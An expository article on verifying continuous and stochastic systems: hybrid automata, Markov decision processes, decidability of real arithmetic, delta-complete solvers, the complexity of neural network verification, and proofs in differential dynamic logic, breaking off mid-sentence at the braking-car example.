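# Probabilistic and hybrid logics for verifying stochastic, continuous-valued systems, and their use on neural networks

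## What does it mean to verify a system that is continuous, random, or both?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as its designers require. It began with programs and digital circuits, whose states are discrete (a bit is 0 or 1, a lock is free or taken). Cars, aircraft and water networks are harder to verify because their software measures and controls physical quantities, such as speed and pressure, that change continuously and often partly at random. Engineers call these cyber-physical systems, and researchers have developed logics and algorithms for reasoning about them since the 1990s. In *Trustworthy AI*, the computer scientist Jeannette Wing (2020) proposed these logics as a starting point for verifying AI systems.

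Verification aims to prove M ⊨ P, read as "the model M satisfies the property P". M may be a program or an abstract description of a larger system. In one of Wing's examples, M is a program whose parts run at the same time and share data through locks, and P is "deadlock free", which means the parts never get stuck waiting for each other. A proof of M ⊨ P rules out deadlock in every possible run. If M interacts with its surroundings, the statement becomes E, M ⊨ P, where E states the proof's assumptions about those surroundings. For a self-driving car, E would describe the traffic, roads and pedestrians, and the proof would not cover a road that E leaves out.

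Engineers test a system by running it on chosen inputs and observing what happens. Platzer (2012) points out in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* that one crash in a test is good evidence that a car is unsafe. Engineers can also use the crash to find the fault. A hundred runs without a crash are much weaker evidence of safety, because most physical systems have infinitely many states and no finite set of tests reaches them all. A proof covers all of these states at once. When a proof attempt fails, the tool can sometimes return a counterexample, which is an input or a run on which P is false. The designer can use it to find the fault, just as with a failed test.

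### Models that flow and jump

The simplest continuous model is a differential equation, a rule for how fast a quantity changes. Platzer's example is a car on a straight road at constant velocity v. If p is its position, then p′ = v, where the prime marks the rate of change, so p(t) = p(0) + vt. Suppose the car starts at 10 metres and drives at 20 metres per second, and P is "for the first four seconds the car stays short of the junction at 100 metres". The position 10 + 20t increases with time and is 90 at t = 4, so P holds. This algebra shows that the car is short of the junction at every instant from 0 to 4 seconds, while a simulation that records the position every tenth of a second checks only 41 instants.

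Software adds jumps. In a hybrid system the state flows continuously under differential equations and also jumps in discrete steps, as when a controller applies the brakes. Henzinger, in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, models such systems as a finite graph. Each node is a mode with its own differential equation and a condition for remaining there, and each edge is a switch with a condition for taking it. His thermostat has one variable, the temperature x, and two modes:

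- Off: x′ = −0.1x. The heater may come on once x is below 19, and must do so by the time x falls to 18.
- On: x′ = 5 − 0.1x. The heater may go off once x is above 21, and must do so by the time x rises to 22.

The system starts in Off at 20 degrees. The temperature then follows x(t) = 20e^(−0.1t), falling to 19 after about 0.51 time units and to 18 after about 1.05. The heater may come on at any moment between these two times. This choice is nondeterministic, meaning that the model leaves it open and assigns no probabilities to the options. A proof that the temperature always stays between 18 and 22 has to hold for every switching time the model allows, even those an engineer may think unlikely.

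### Models with chance in them

Probability is stronger information, since it fixes how often each outcome occurs in the long run. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, explain the difference with a children's board game in which players try to gather all the fruit from an orchard before a raven arrives. Their small version has two kinds of fruit, with two pieces of each, and the raven starts two steps away. Each throw of the die has four equally likely results: the first kind of fruit, the second kind, a basket, or the raven, which then moves one step.

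In each round, the raven advances with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays where it is, whatever happened earlier. Its position therefore forms a Markov chain, a model in which the present state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. The raven arrives within three rounds if at least two of the three throws are raven throws, which has probability 10/64, or about 16%.

A player who throws the basket chooses which of the remaining fruit to take, so the game involves decisions as well as chance. A model with both is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent picks an action in each state and chance then determines the next state. A policy is a rule that settles every decision in advance, and fixing one turns the MDP back into a Markov chain. The probability of winning therefore depends on the policy. A verifier computes the maximum over all policies if it assumes the agent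 is trying to win, and the minimum if it assumes the agent is trying to prevent a win. The small game has 90 states and the full game around 22,500.

In safety work the agent is often hostile or unknown. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes security models in which open choices represent an attacker's moves and probabilities represent the random generation of keys. Replacing such a choice with a coin toss is a mistake. If an attacker can choose between two routes that succeed with probability 0.1 and 0.3, the defender can guarantee only that the attack succeeds with probability at most 0.3. A fair coin toss between the routes gives 0.2, which understates the risk from an attacker who knows which route is better.

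Noise can also act continuously. The standard model for this is Brownian motion, named after the jitter of small particles in a fluid. Imada and Hsu (2026), in *A Hoare Logic for Continuous-Time Stochastic Processes*, build it from a random walk in which a particle moves √dt to the left or right in every short interval dt, each with probability one half. With dt = 1/4, the particle makes four moves of 1/2 in a second and ends at −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Each move adds (√dt)² = dt to the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and there are 1/dt moves in a second, so the variance after one second is 1 for any dt. As dt shrinks towards zero, the end position approaches a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same variance. The moves have size √dt because with moves of size dt, the variance after one second would be dt, and the noise would disappear in the limit.

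A stochastic differential equation, dx = b dt + σ dW, adds this noise to an ordinary rate of change. Here b is the drift, dW is the Brownian increment and σ sets the strength of the noise. If gusts of wind disturb the car from before, its motion might follow dp = 20 dt + 0.5 dW. After four seconds its mean position is still 90 metres, but its position now has a variance of 0.5² × 4 = 1, and so a standard deviation of one metre. The junction is ten standard deviations from the mean. The car will almost certainly not reach it in those four seconds, but it could, so the property P from above is no longer true of every run.

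The gap widens over unlimited time. Imada and Hsu prove that a Brownian particle that starts at 0 takes D² seconds on average to leave the band between −D and D, or four seconds for D = 2. So "the particle never leaves the band" is false for every width, and a useful P has to name a probability, a time limit or both. Platzer uses the term stochastic hybrid system for models that combine such noise with the flows and jumps of a hybrid system.

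### Safety and liveness

Verification also distinguishes safety properties, which state that "nothing bad happens", from liveness properties, which state that "something good eventually happens". Wing repeats these slogans in the later *Communications of the ACM* version of *Trustworthy AI*. For the thermostat, "the temperature never falls below 18" is a safety property and "the heater eventually comes on" is a liveness property. A finite run that reaches 17.9 degrees refutes the first, but no finite run can refute the second, because the heater might still come on later. A safety proof therefore has to show that the system cannot reach a bad state, while a liveness proof has to deal with infinite runs, of which Henzinger counts only those in which time increases without bound. Most of the work on controllers and neural networks concerns safety.

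### A neural network as a mathematical object

A verifier treats a feed-forward neural network as a function f from one list of real numbers to another. The network alternates between an affine map, which multiplies the list by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector, and an activation function, which acts on each entry separately. The most common activation function in verification work is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max{0, x}, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

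For example, a network might have one input x, two hidden units h₁ = max{0, x} and h₂ = max{0, x − 1}, and the output y = h₁ − 2h₂. Below x = 0, both units are zero, so y = 0. Between 0 and 1, only h₁ is active, so y = x. Above 1, both are active, so y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The graph has three straight pieces and peaks at y = 1.

Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function. For a fixed pattern of active units, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so the network is a chain of affine maps, which is itself affine. The inputs that produce a given pattern satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so they form a region with flat sides. There are finitely many patterns, and the pieces meet without gaps because ReLU is continuous. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) restates the known converse, that ReLU networks can compute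 every continuous piecewise linear function exactly. Large networks are difficult to verify because they can have so many pieces. With 100 hidden units there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰, although many of them may fit no input.

### Sound and complete

The small network illustrates two terms central to much of the field. Let P be the property "for every x from 0 to 2, the output y is at most 1". One method checks each linear piece of the network. Since y = x up to x = 1 and y = 2 − x after that, y never exceeds 1, which proves P. A quicker method passes only ranges through the network. This puts h₁ between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y = h₁ − 2h₂ must lie between −2 and 2. That range is correct, because it contains the true range of 0 to 1, but it is too loose to prove P. It is loose because the method lets h₁ and h₂ vary independently, when both grow with x.

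Both methods are sound, which means that whenever they declare a system safe, the claim is true of the model. Only the piece-by-piece method is also complete, meaning it can prove every true claim of the kind it handles. Neither property alone makes a tool useful, since a tool that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "safe" is complete but also approves every false claim. Designers usually give up completeness first, because a loose bound can leave a true claim unproved, while an unsound one could lead to the loss of the aircraft. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) sorts the techniques for networks in the same way, into complete methods that solve a system of constraints and approximate ones that push a whole infinite set of inputs through the network at once. For some classes of question no complete method can exist, and the next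 section explains which ones.

A soundness guarantee also covers only the mathematical model, which uses exact real numbers, whereas a computer chip rounds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that 3% of the verification tools' verdicts were wrong on a benchmark that Manino and colleagues built to expose rounding errors. In the field's 2025 annual competition, the same verification run could give different results on different hardware. A theorem about f cannot rule out these implementation failures.

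### Wing's argument

Wing argues for bringing these methods to AI because a machine-learned model differs from an ordinary program in two ways. First, its verification has to account for data, so she writes the task as D, M ⊨ P, where M is the model, P is the property to verify, and D describes the data, including data the model has not yet seen. Second, both M and P have what she calls an "inherent probabilistic nature", which is why she appeals to the cyber-physical community.

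She observes that M's inputs come from the real world, perhaps as a stochastic process (a quantity that evolves randomly in time), and that its outputs have probabilities attached. She adds that M also operates internally over probabilities, such as the labels on a network's edges. The properties people want P to express, she observes, are also statements about real numbers and chance. Robustness is a condition on continuous variables. Fairness involves an expected loss, and differential privacy, a guarantee for the people whose data a program uses, limits a difference between probabilities. Discrete logic, the usual language of M ⊨ P, fits none of this well. So she calls for techniques that work over "reals, non-linear functions, probability distributions, stochastic processes, and so on". She writes that "one stepping stone to verifying AI systems is probabilistic logics and hybrid logics",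 since the cyber-physical community already uses them.

Wing's earlier post for Microsoft Research, *Cyber-physical systems you can bet your life on*, gives the background. Proving a drone safe requires reasoning about discrete software and continuous motion together, and also about uncertainty from weather, people and faulty sensors. Hybrid automata and differential dynamic logic, a logic for proving what holds after a hybrid system runs, address the combination of software and motion, while probabilistic models and logics address the uncertainty. According to the post, the hybrid tools of the time supported only tens of state variables, orders of magnitude fewer than a working system has. Wing has kept to the proposal, and notes from her June 2025 lecture again list hybrid automata and differential dynamic logic as existing approaches.

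One part of the argument needs correcting, because a trained network of the kind defined above is deterministic and always gives the same output for the same input. Its weights can be any real numbers, such as the −2 in the example, so they are not probabilities. Training is often random, but the weights are fixed once it ends. A classifier may produce outputs that add up to one, and a language model computes a probability for each possible next word, but both compute these numbers deterministically. Chance enters when a program samples a word from those probabilities. Exceptions include Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are random variables, and variational autoencoders, which *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) treats as stochastic networks.

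The randomness is therefore mostly outside the network, in its inputs, in the physical system it controls, or in the sampling of its outputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents disturbances as a probability distribution over the input. In the small network, if x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, then y exceeds 0.5 exactly when x is between 0.5 and 1.5, which has probability one half, even though nothing inside the network is random. Wing's list of required techniques still applies, because the function f involves real numbers and non-linearity, and its surroundings involve distributions and stochastic processes. But it also follows that many useful claims about a network, of the form "for every input in this set", need no probability.

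### A noisy system to compute with

One small system is enough to compare several of the methods for random systems. Its state is a single number x, which changes in discrete steps:

x(k+1) = 0.8 x(k) + w(k), with x(0) = 0.1.

At each step the state x shrinks by a fifth and then receives a random push w(k), independent of the earlier ones. The push is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 0.001, so its standard deviation is about 0.032. The system is unsafe when the absolute value of x reaches 1. For example, x could be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, with a controller that removes 20% of the error at each step while the wind adds a small random push.

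This is a Markov chain with a continuum of states in place of the raven's three positions, and it contains no open choices. Without the noise, the state would shrink towards zero (0.1, 0.08, 0.064 and so on), and the system would clearly be safe. But normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so some runs reach x = 1. The remaining questions are how probable the unsafe runs are within a given number of steps, and how tight a bound each method can prove on that probability.

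## Which questions about real numbers and nonlinear functions can a computer settle?

A verifier usually turns a safety claim into a formula about real numbers. For the car on the straight road, the formula is ∃t (0 ≤ t ≤ 4 and 10 + 20t ≥ 100), where ∃t means "there is a real number t such that". The formula is true if the car reaches the junction by t = 4, so the car is safe if the formula is false. A class of formulas is decidable if a single program can determine, in finitely many steps, whether any given formula in the class is true. Whether such a program exists depends on which functions the formulas may contain.

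| Formulas may contain | Example | Does a program exist that decides them all? |
|---|---|---|
| Sums, and variables times constants (linear real arithmetic) | Between any two different numbers lies a third | Yes |
| Products of variables (polynomial arithmetic) | x² + bx + 1 = 0 has a solution whenever b ≥ 3 | Yes, but the standard method is doubly exponential in the number of variables |
| Polynomials and the exponential function | eˣ = 3x has a solution | Yes, if Schanuel's conjecture is true |
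| Polynomials and the sine function | sin x = x/2 has a positive solution | No |

### Eliminating quantifiers

The quantifiers "there is" and "for all" make formulas hard to decide because they range over infinitely many numbers. Quantifier elimination replaces a formula with an equivalent one that has no quantifiers. Once it has removed every variable, only comparisons between fixed numbers remain, such as 9 ≥ 4.

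In linear arithmetic, some z satisfies x < z < y exactly when x < y. If z has several bounds, a suitable z exists exactly when every lower bound is less than every upper bound. Ten lower and ten upper bounds on z therefore become 100 inequalities without z. If half of these are lower bounds on the next variable and half are upper bounds, removing that variable leaves 2,500 inequalities. Removing a third variable after another even split leaves over 1.5 million, although many are redundant. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) point out in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* that quantifier elimination has a doubly exponential lower bound even for linear formulas. Many safety checks don't need full quantifier elimination because they contain only "there is" quantifiers. If such a check is a plain list of linear inequalities that must all hold, linear programming settles it in polynomial time.

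*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) presents another proof that linear arithmetic is decidable. The proof represents each real number as an infinite string of binary digits and builds a finite automaton that reads several strings side by side. The automaton checks a sum digit by digit, with a carry, as in school arithmetic. Erasing one string from the automaton's labels expresses "there is", and a sentence is true exactly when the final automaton accepts some input.

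Alfred Tarski proved that polynomial arithmetic is decidable too. The quantifier in ∃x (x² + bx + 1 = 0) is easy to eliminate by hand, leaving a condition on b alone. Completing the square turns the equation into (x + b/2)² = b²/4 − 1. The left side ranges over all non-negative numbers, so a solution exists exactly when b²/4 − 1 ≥ 0, which means b² ≥ 4. The sentence in the table becomes "b² ≥ 4 whenever b ≥ 3", which is true because b² is then at least 9.

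Cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which George Collins introduced in 1975, does this mechanically for any number of variables. It divides space into cells on which no polynomial in the formula changes sign, so that testing one point per cell is enough. For x² + bx + 1 it works in two stages:

- It finds the values of b at which the number of solutions changes. These are −2 and 2, and they cut the b-axis into five cells: the two points and the three intervals around them.
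- Above each of these cells it cuts the x-direction at the solutions. With two solutions there are five cells (the two solutions and the three gaps), with one solution there are three, and with none there is one. From left to right this gives 5 + 3 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 17 cells.

The polynomial has a zero above each of the five cells on the b-axis except the interval between −2 and 2, so the condition is again b² ≥ 4. With more variables, each elimination produces more polynomials of higher degree for the next one, and the number of cells can grow doubly exponentially. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 256 for n = 3, about 4.3 billion for n = 5, and a 309-digit number for n = 10. Exact polynomial methods therefore work on small problems but rarely on large ones.

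### Exponentials and sine

Tarski also asked whether the real numbers remain decidable once formulas may contain eˣ, a question open since the 1950s. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that they do if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This unproved conjecture concerns which algebraic relations can hold between numbers and their exponentials. It matters because a program has to recognise when an expression is exactly zero. A program can compute e² − 7.389 to enough digits to show that it is not zero, but if an expression is exactly zero, no number of digits proves it. *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (2025) lists neural network verification, stochastic games and differential privacy among the fields that build on Macintyre and Wilkie's conditional result.

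No program can decide every formula about real numbers that includes sine. Sine is zero exactly at the whole-number multiples of π, and π is its only zero between 3 and 4. A formula can therefore introduce a number p with 3 < p < 4 and sin p = 0, and then sin(px) = 0 holds exactly when x is an integer. Adding that condition for x and for y turns "x² − 2y² = 1 has a solution in positive integers" into a formula about real numbers. A program that decided all such formulas could determine whether any given polynomial equation has an integer solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no program can do that. The construction uses only "there is" quantifiers, so even the simple form that most safety checks take is undecidable once sine is allowed.

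### Deciding up to a small error

Engineers still need answers about sines and exponentials. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, make the problem decidable by allowing a small error in one direction. The user bounds the range of every variable and chooses a positive number δ. The solver then returns one of two answers:

- "unsat": no values satisfy the formula.
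- "δ-sat": some values satisfy a weakened formula in which each condition may fail by up to δ, so that x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ δ.

If both answers are true, the solver may return either. This is enough for safety proofs. The formula describes a run that reaches an unsafe state, so "unsat" rules out every such run without error, and the tolerance affects only the other answer.

Suppose a knock at time 0 displaces a damped robot arm by t·e^(−t) metres at time t. The displacement peaks at t = 1, at 1/e or about 0.3679, so the arm misses an obstacle at 0.37 by about two millimetres. To prove this for the first five time units, a solver has to refute the formula "0 ≤ t ≤ 5 and t·e^(−t) ≥ 0.37". With δ = 0.01 the weakened condition is t·e^(−t) ≥ 0.36, which t = 1 satisfies, so the solver may return "δ-sat", a false alarm. With δ = 0.001 the threshold is 0.369, which the arm never reaches, so the solver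 has to return "unsat".

The proof that this always works uses a grid. The slope of t·e^(−t) stays between −1 and 1 in this range, so if grid points are 0.0004 apart, the displacement at any time is within 0.0002 of the displacement at the nearest grid point. A program evaluates all 12,501 points with an error of at most 0.0001 and finds no value above 0.368, so the arm never passes 0.3683. The same argument works for sine, for solutions of well-behaved differential equations, and for any other function that a program can approximate to any precision.

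With ten variables, a grid this fine would have about 10⁴¹ points. Practical solvers such as dReal, which Gao, Kong and Clarke published in 2013, instead split the range into boxes and compute bounds for a whole box at once. For t between 2 and 2.5, e^(−t) is at most 0.136, so the displacement is at most 2.5 × 0.136 = 0.34 and the solver discards the box. Near the peak, it needs boxes about 0.005 wide.

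The problem is still hard in the worst case. Gao and colleagues show that it is NP-complete for formulas with exponentials and trigonometric functions. NP is the class of problems for which a program can quickly check a "yes" answer when given a suitable certificate, such as a solution. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and all known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case. With differential equations the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder still. Both versions are at least decidable, but Gao and colleagues prove that removing either the bounds on the variables or δ makes the general problem undecidable again.

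They also argue that false alarms are useful, since a system that a tiny perturbation makes unsafe can hardly count as safe. This is reasonable for the robot arm, because few engineers would accept a gap of two millimetres. But δ applies to the numbers in the formula, so it may not match any physical tolerance. If the engineer gives the displacement in kilometres, the condition becomes 0.001·t·e^(−t) ≥ 0.00037. With δ = 0.001, the weakened condition only requires the left side to be at least −0.00063, which is always true. The solver could raise a false alarm even if the obstacle stood a metre beyond the arm's furthest reach. A "δ-sat" answer should therefore be checked in physical units, or the solver run again with a smaller δ.

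### Where hybrid automata become undecidable

The basic safety question for a hybrid automaton is reachability, or whether some run leads from an initial state to an unsafe one. Alur and Dill showed in 1994 that reachability is decidable for timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks that run at rate 1. A switch may compare clocks with whole numbers and reset them to zero. Two clocks at 0.3 and 0.7 behave like two clocks at 0.2 and 0.9, because in both cases the second clock reaches 1 first. Grouping states this way leaves only finitely many groups to search.

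In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1998), Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues found a larger decidable class, the initialised rectangular automata. Each variable's rate of change may vary within a fixed interval, such as 1 to 2, and the automaton must reset a variable whenever a switch changes that variable's interval.

Without this reset rule, reachability is undecidable, because the automaton can then imitate a counter machine. This is a simple computer with two whole-number counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero, and no program can determine for every such machine whether it will halt. The automaton stores a counter value n as x = 2^(−n), so adding 1 to the counter means halving x. It does this by setting a second variable y to 0, letting x fall at rate 2 while y rises at rate 1, and switching when x reaches 0. For n = 3, x starts at 1/8 and takes 1/16 of a time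 unit to reach 0, so y ends at 1/16, which represents n = 4. The reset rule prevents this construction because x must keep its value when its rate changes.

Physical quantities often break the reset rule. Between 18 and 22 degrees, the thermostat's temperature changes at a rate between −2.2 and −1.8 with the heater off and between 2.8 and 3.2 with it on, but it does not jump to a preset value when the heater switches. This thermostat is still easy to analyse by hand, since undecidability only means that no single program can settle the question for every automaton in the class.

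The counter machine also needs unrealistic precision, because a counter value of 100 corresponds to x ≈ 10⁻³⁰. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) avoids this problem by restricting differential dynamic logic to claims that survive sufficiently small disturbances, and proves that every true reachability claim of this kind has a proof. Another approach is to limit the running time and the number of jumps. A single formula can then describe every run, and a solver with tolerance δ either proves the system safe up to those limits or finds that a small perturbation would make it unsafe.

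### Neural networks

Checking a linear property of a ReLU network is a problem in linear arithmetic. Each unit y = max{0, z} becomes the condition "(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z)", where z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant. The weights are fixed numbers, so the formula contains no products of variables. Its length grows polynomially with the size of the network.

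The earlier piece-by-piece proof that the small network's output never exceeds 1 amounts to refuting such a formula. Each pattern of active and inactive units leaves a linear program, and none of these programs has a solution with 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and y > 1. A large network can have far too many patterns to try, but a single pattern can serve as a certificate that a bad input exists, because linear programming can quickly check whether any bad input produces that pattern. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses this argument to prove that deciding whether a bad input exists is in NP. This proof replaces an earlier one by Katz and colleagues, which used the input itself as the certificate without showing that it can be written with manageably few digits.

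The problem is also NP-complete, because networks can encode 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether many small "or" conditions can all be satisfied at once. If three inputs are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max{0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃} is 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise, so it computes "or". "Not" is 1 − x, and "and" is a sum that has to reach its maximum. This encoding can fail if inputs may take values between 0 and 1. At x = 1/2, both "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x" equal 1, although no true-or-false value satisfies both. The network therefore needs extra units that force each input to be 0 or 1, for example by requiring max{0, ½ − x} + max{0, x − ½} to equal ½. Earlier proofs mishandled this step, and Sälzer and Lange repaired it. They also show that the problem stays NP-complete even with a single hidden layer and one output. If the number of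 ReLU units is bounded, the problem takes only polynomial time.

Properties of physical systems are often polynomial. For example, a car at speed v with braking power b can stop within distance d if v² ≤ 2bd. Checking a ReLU network against such a condition is still decidable by Tarski's result, and the verifier Mosaic does this with a solver for polynomial constraints. Training leads to polynomial formulas even for a ReLU network with linear outputs, because the weights become unknowns that are multiplied together. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), deciding whether some weights bring the training error below a given threshold is as hard as deciding any polynomial formula with only "there is" quantifiers. This is true even of ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs.

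Sigmoid and tanh units involve the exponential function. The sigmoid is σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), so y = σ(x) becomes (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ. Any program that decides the reals with exponentials would therefore also verify these networks, and by Macintyre and Wilkie's result such a program exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) also proves a converse, that a program that verifies all networks built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU(x) = ln(max{0, x} + 1) would settle Tarski's question. The converse is easy to overstate because it requires the program to handle NLReLU, which is much less common than the other three functions.

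The proof needs NLReLU to construct the logarithm. For x between 0 and 1,

ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

At x = 1/2 the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which sum to −0.693, the logarithm of 1/2. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the network formulas can then express multiplication and finally the exponential. Isac and colleagues left the case without NLReLU to future work. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh units, their paper therefore shows that verification is decidable if the reals with exponentials are, but it does not show that the two problems are equivalent or that verification is undecidable. *Verisig* (2018) proves, without relying on a conjecture, that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions on their weights.

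Allowing a tolerance removes most of the difference between activation functions. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) consider a version of the verification problem in which the verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the bad region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away, and may give either answer in between. This problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other smooth activation functions, even if no layer has more than six units.

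Applying a network repeatedly, as a controller does, makes the problem much harder. Bournez and colleagues feed the output of a ReLU network back in as its next input and ask whether the output ever enters a bad region. They show that such a network can simulate any computer program with at most four units per layer. It stores the program's memory in the base-4 digits of a single number, using only the digits 1 and 3. A number that starts with 1 then lies between 1/3 and 1/2, and one that starts with 3 lies between 5/6 and 1. The gap between these ranges lets a continuous function read the first digit.

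The difficulty therefore depends on the time limit. The problem is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary, so that 1,000 steps take 1,000 symbols. If the limit is written in binary, a short input can allow exponentially many steps, and the problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. With no time limit, it is undecidable. Making the network narrower does not make the problem easier, and Bournez and colleagues conclude that only restrictions on the network's weights or its behaviour over time could make it tractable. Like the counter machine, their simulation depends on exact real numbers, and they make no claims about its behaviour under small errors.

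## How does a hybrid logic prove safety over unlimited time?

Although reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata in general, a safety proof for one system can cover runs of any length if it uses an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true. The proof shows that the invariant holds at the start, that no step of the system breaks it, and that every state satisfying it is safe. Platzer first published differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for writing these proofs, in 2007.

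### Hybrid programs

dL describes a hybrid system as a small program. There are six kinds of program, in which α and β stand for smaller programs, e and f(x) are polynomials, and Q is a formula of real arithmetic.

| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | Sets x to the current value of e |
| ?Q | Continues if Q is true and otherwise discards the run |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | Follows the differential equation for any length of time, without leaving the domain Q |
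| α ∪ β | Runs either α or β |
| α; β | Runs α and then β |
| α* | Runs α any finite number of times, including zero |

These combine to form familiar commands. For example, "if Q then α else β" is (?Q; α) ∪ (?¬Q; β), because the tests discard whichever branch does not apply. The choice α ∪ β is nondeterministic, and only the stochastic extension SdL adds probabilities.

The formula [α]P is true in a state if P holds in every state that α can reach from there, and ⟨α⟩P is true if P holds in at least one of them. Both formulas concern the states in which α ends. A differential equation may stop at any moment, so every state along the motion is a possible end state, and a proof of [α]P shows that P holds throughout the motion.

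Platzer uses a car that must not pass a stoplight at position m. Its position is x, its speed v and its acceleration a. It can accelerate at A ≥ 0 or brake at b > 0, and its controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds:

car = ( ((?χ; a := A) ∪ a := −b); t := 0; x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T )*

In each round, the controller may always brake, and it may accelerate if the test χ is true. The car then moves for up to T seconds, measured by the clock t. The condition v ≥ 0 keeps the car from rolling backwards when it brakes. The program is a control envelope, which describes all the actions that the proof will show to be safe, so the proof covers both cautious and aggressive drivers.

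A badly chosen test or domain can make a safety claim trivially true, because [α]P also holds when α has no runs. If the modeller added x ≤ m to the domain, the car would be "safe" for any χ, because the model would exclude every run that passes the light. A domain should therefore contain only facts about the physics or the timing. A car that never moves is also safe, so Platzer adds a liveness claim, written with ⟨car⟩, that the car can get past any given point if the light is far enough away.

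### Taking a program apart

A dL proof breaks a program into smaller pieces until only real arithmetic is left, which Tarski's method can decide. Four of the rules replace a formula with an equivalent one:

- [x := e]P becomes P with e in place of x.
- [?Q]P becomes "if Q then P".
- [α ∪ β]P becomes "[α]P and [β]P".
- [α; β]P becomes [α][β]P.

The soundness of these rules follows directly from what the programs do. For example, the runs of α ∪ β are exactly the runs of α together with the runs of β. Logicians have to check each rule only once. After that, every proof that uses the rules correctly is sound, however long it is.

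Proving a loop safe requires an invariant J. If J → [α]J is true in every state, the loop rule gives J → [α*]J. This is induction on the number of rounds. J is true after zero rounds, and if it is true after k rounds, it is also true after k + 1. Unrolling the loop a hundred times would find any fault that appears within a hundred rounds, but it would not rule out a fault in a later round.

The hard part is choosing J. For the car, the safety condition x ≤ m is not an invariant, because a car one metre before the light and moving at 20 metres per second satisfies it and then drives through the light. J has to include the speed as well.

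### Differential equations without their solutions

If a differential equation has a polynomial solution, a dL proof can substitute the solution and check whether P holds at every time t. This works for a braking car, whose position after t seconds is x + vt − bt²/2. But the rotation x′ = y, y′ = −x has solutions that involve sines and cosines, and no program can decide all formulas that contain sine.

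Differential invariants can prove safety without solving the differential equations. To prove that e ≥ 0 stays true, the prover differentiates e, replaces each derivative x′ with the right-hand side of its equation, and checks that the result is at least 0 throughout the domain. For the rotation x′ = y, y′ = −x and e = x² + y² − 1, the result is 2x·y + 2y·(−x) = 0, so a point that starts outside the unit circle never enters it. The rule is sound because, by the mean value theorem, e can fall from a non-negative value to a negative one only if its derivative is negative at some moment in between.

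Platzer shows that assuming e ≥ 0 while checking the derivative is unsound, even though the loop rule allows assuming J while checking that a round preserves J. Take x′ = 1, y′ = y and e = −(x − y)², so that e ≥ 0 means x = y. The derivative of e is −2(x − y)(1 − y), which is 0 whenever x = y, so assuming e ≥ 0 would lead to the false conclusion that x and y stay equal if they start equal. From x = y = 0, x reaches 1 after one second while y is still 0.

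A differential cut soundly adds an assumption to a proof. The prover first shows that some condition C is invariant and then adds C to the domain, which removes no runs because none of them would have left C. In one of Platzer's examples, x′ = (x − 3)⁴ + y⁵ and y′ = y², and the claim is that x³ ≥ −1 stays true if y⁵ ≥ 0 at the start. The derivative of x³ is 3x²((x − 3)⁴ + y⁵), which could be negative if y were negative. But the derivative of y⁵ is 5y⁶, so y⁵ ≥ 0 is invariant, and once it is in the domain the derivative of x³ is never negative. Gentzen proved that such intermediate lemmas are never necessary in ordinary first-order logic, although proofs without them can be much longer. Platzer proved that some properties have no proof without differential cuts.

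Differential ghosts are extra variables that exist only in the proof. Under x′ = −x, a positive x shrinks towards 0 but stays positive. Its derivative is negative, so x > 0 fails the test for a differential invariant. The prover can add a ghost y with y′ = y/2, which makes the derivative of xy² equal to −xy² + 2xy·(y/2) = 0. If y starts at 1/√x, the equation xy² = 1 therefore stays true, and it can only be true if x is positive.

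A ghost is sound if it does not affect the original variables and its solution lasts as long as theirs. Suppose x′ = 1 with x = 0 at the start, and a prover adds the ghost y′ = 1 + y² with y = 0. Then y = tan t, which becomes infinite after about 1.57 seconds. The combined system has no runs beyond that time, so the proof would wrongly conclude that x never reaches 2. dL therefore accepts ghosts whose equations are linear in the new variable, and requires a proof of boundedness for others (Panja and Platzer, 2026, *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance*).

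### The braking car

The claim to prove is J → [car] x ≤ m, where J is the condition

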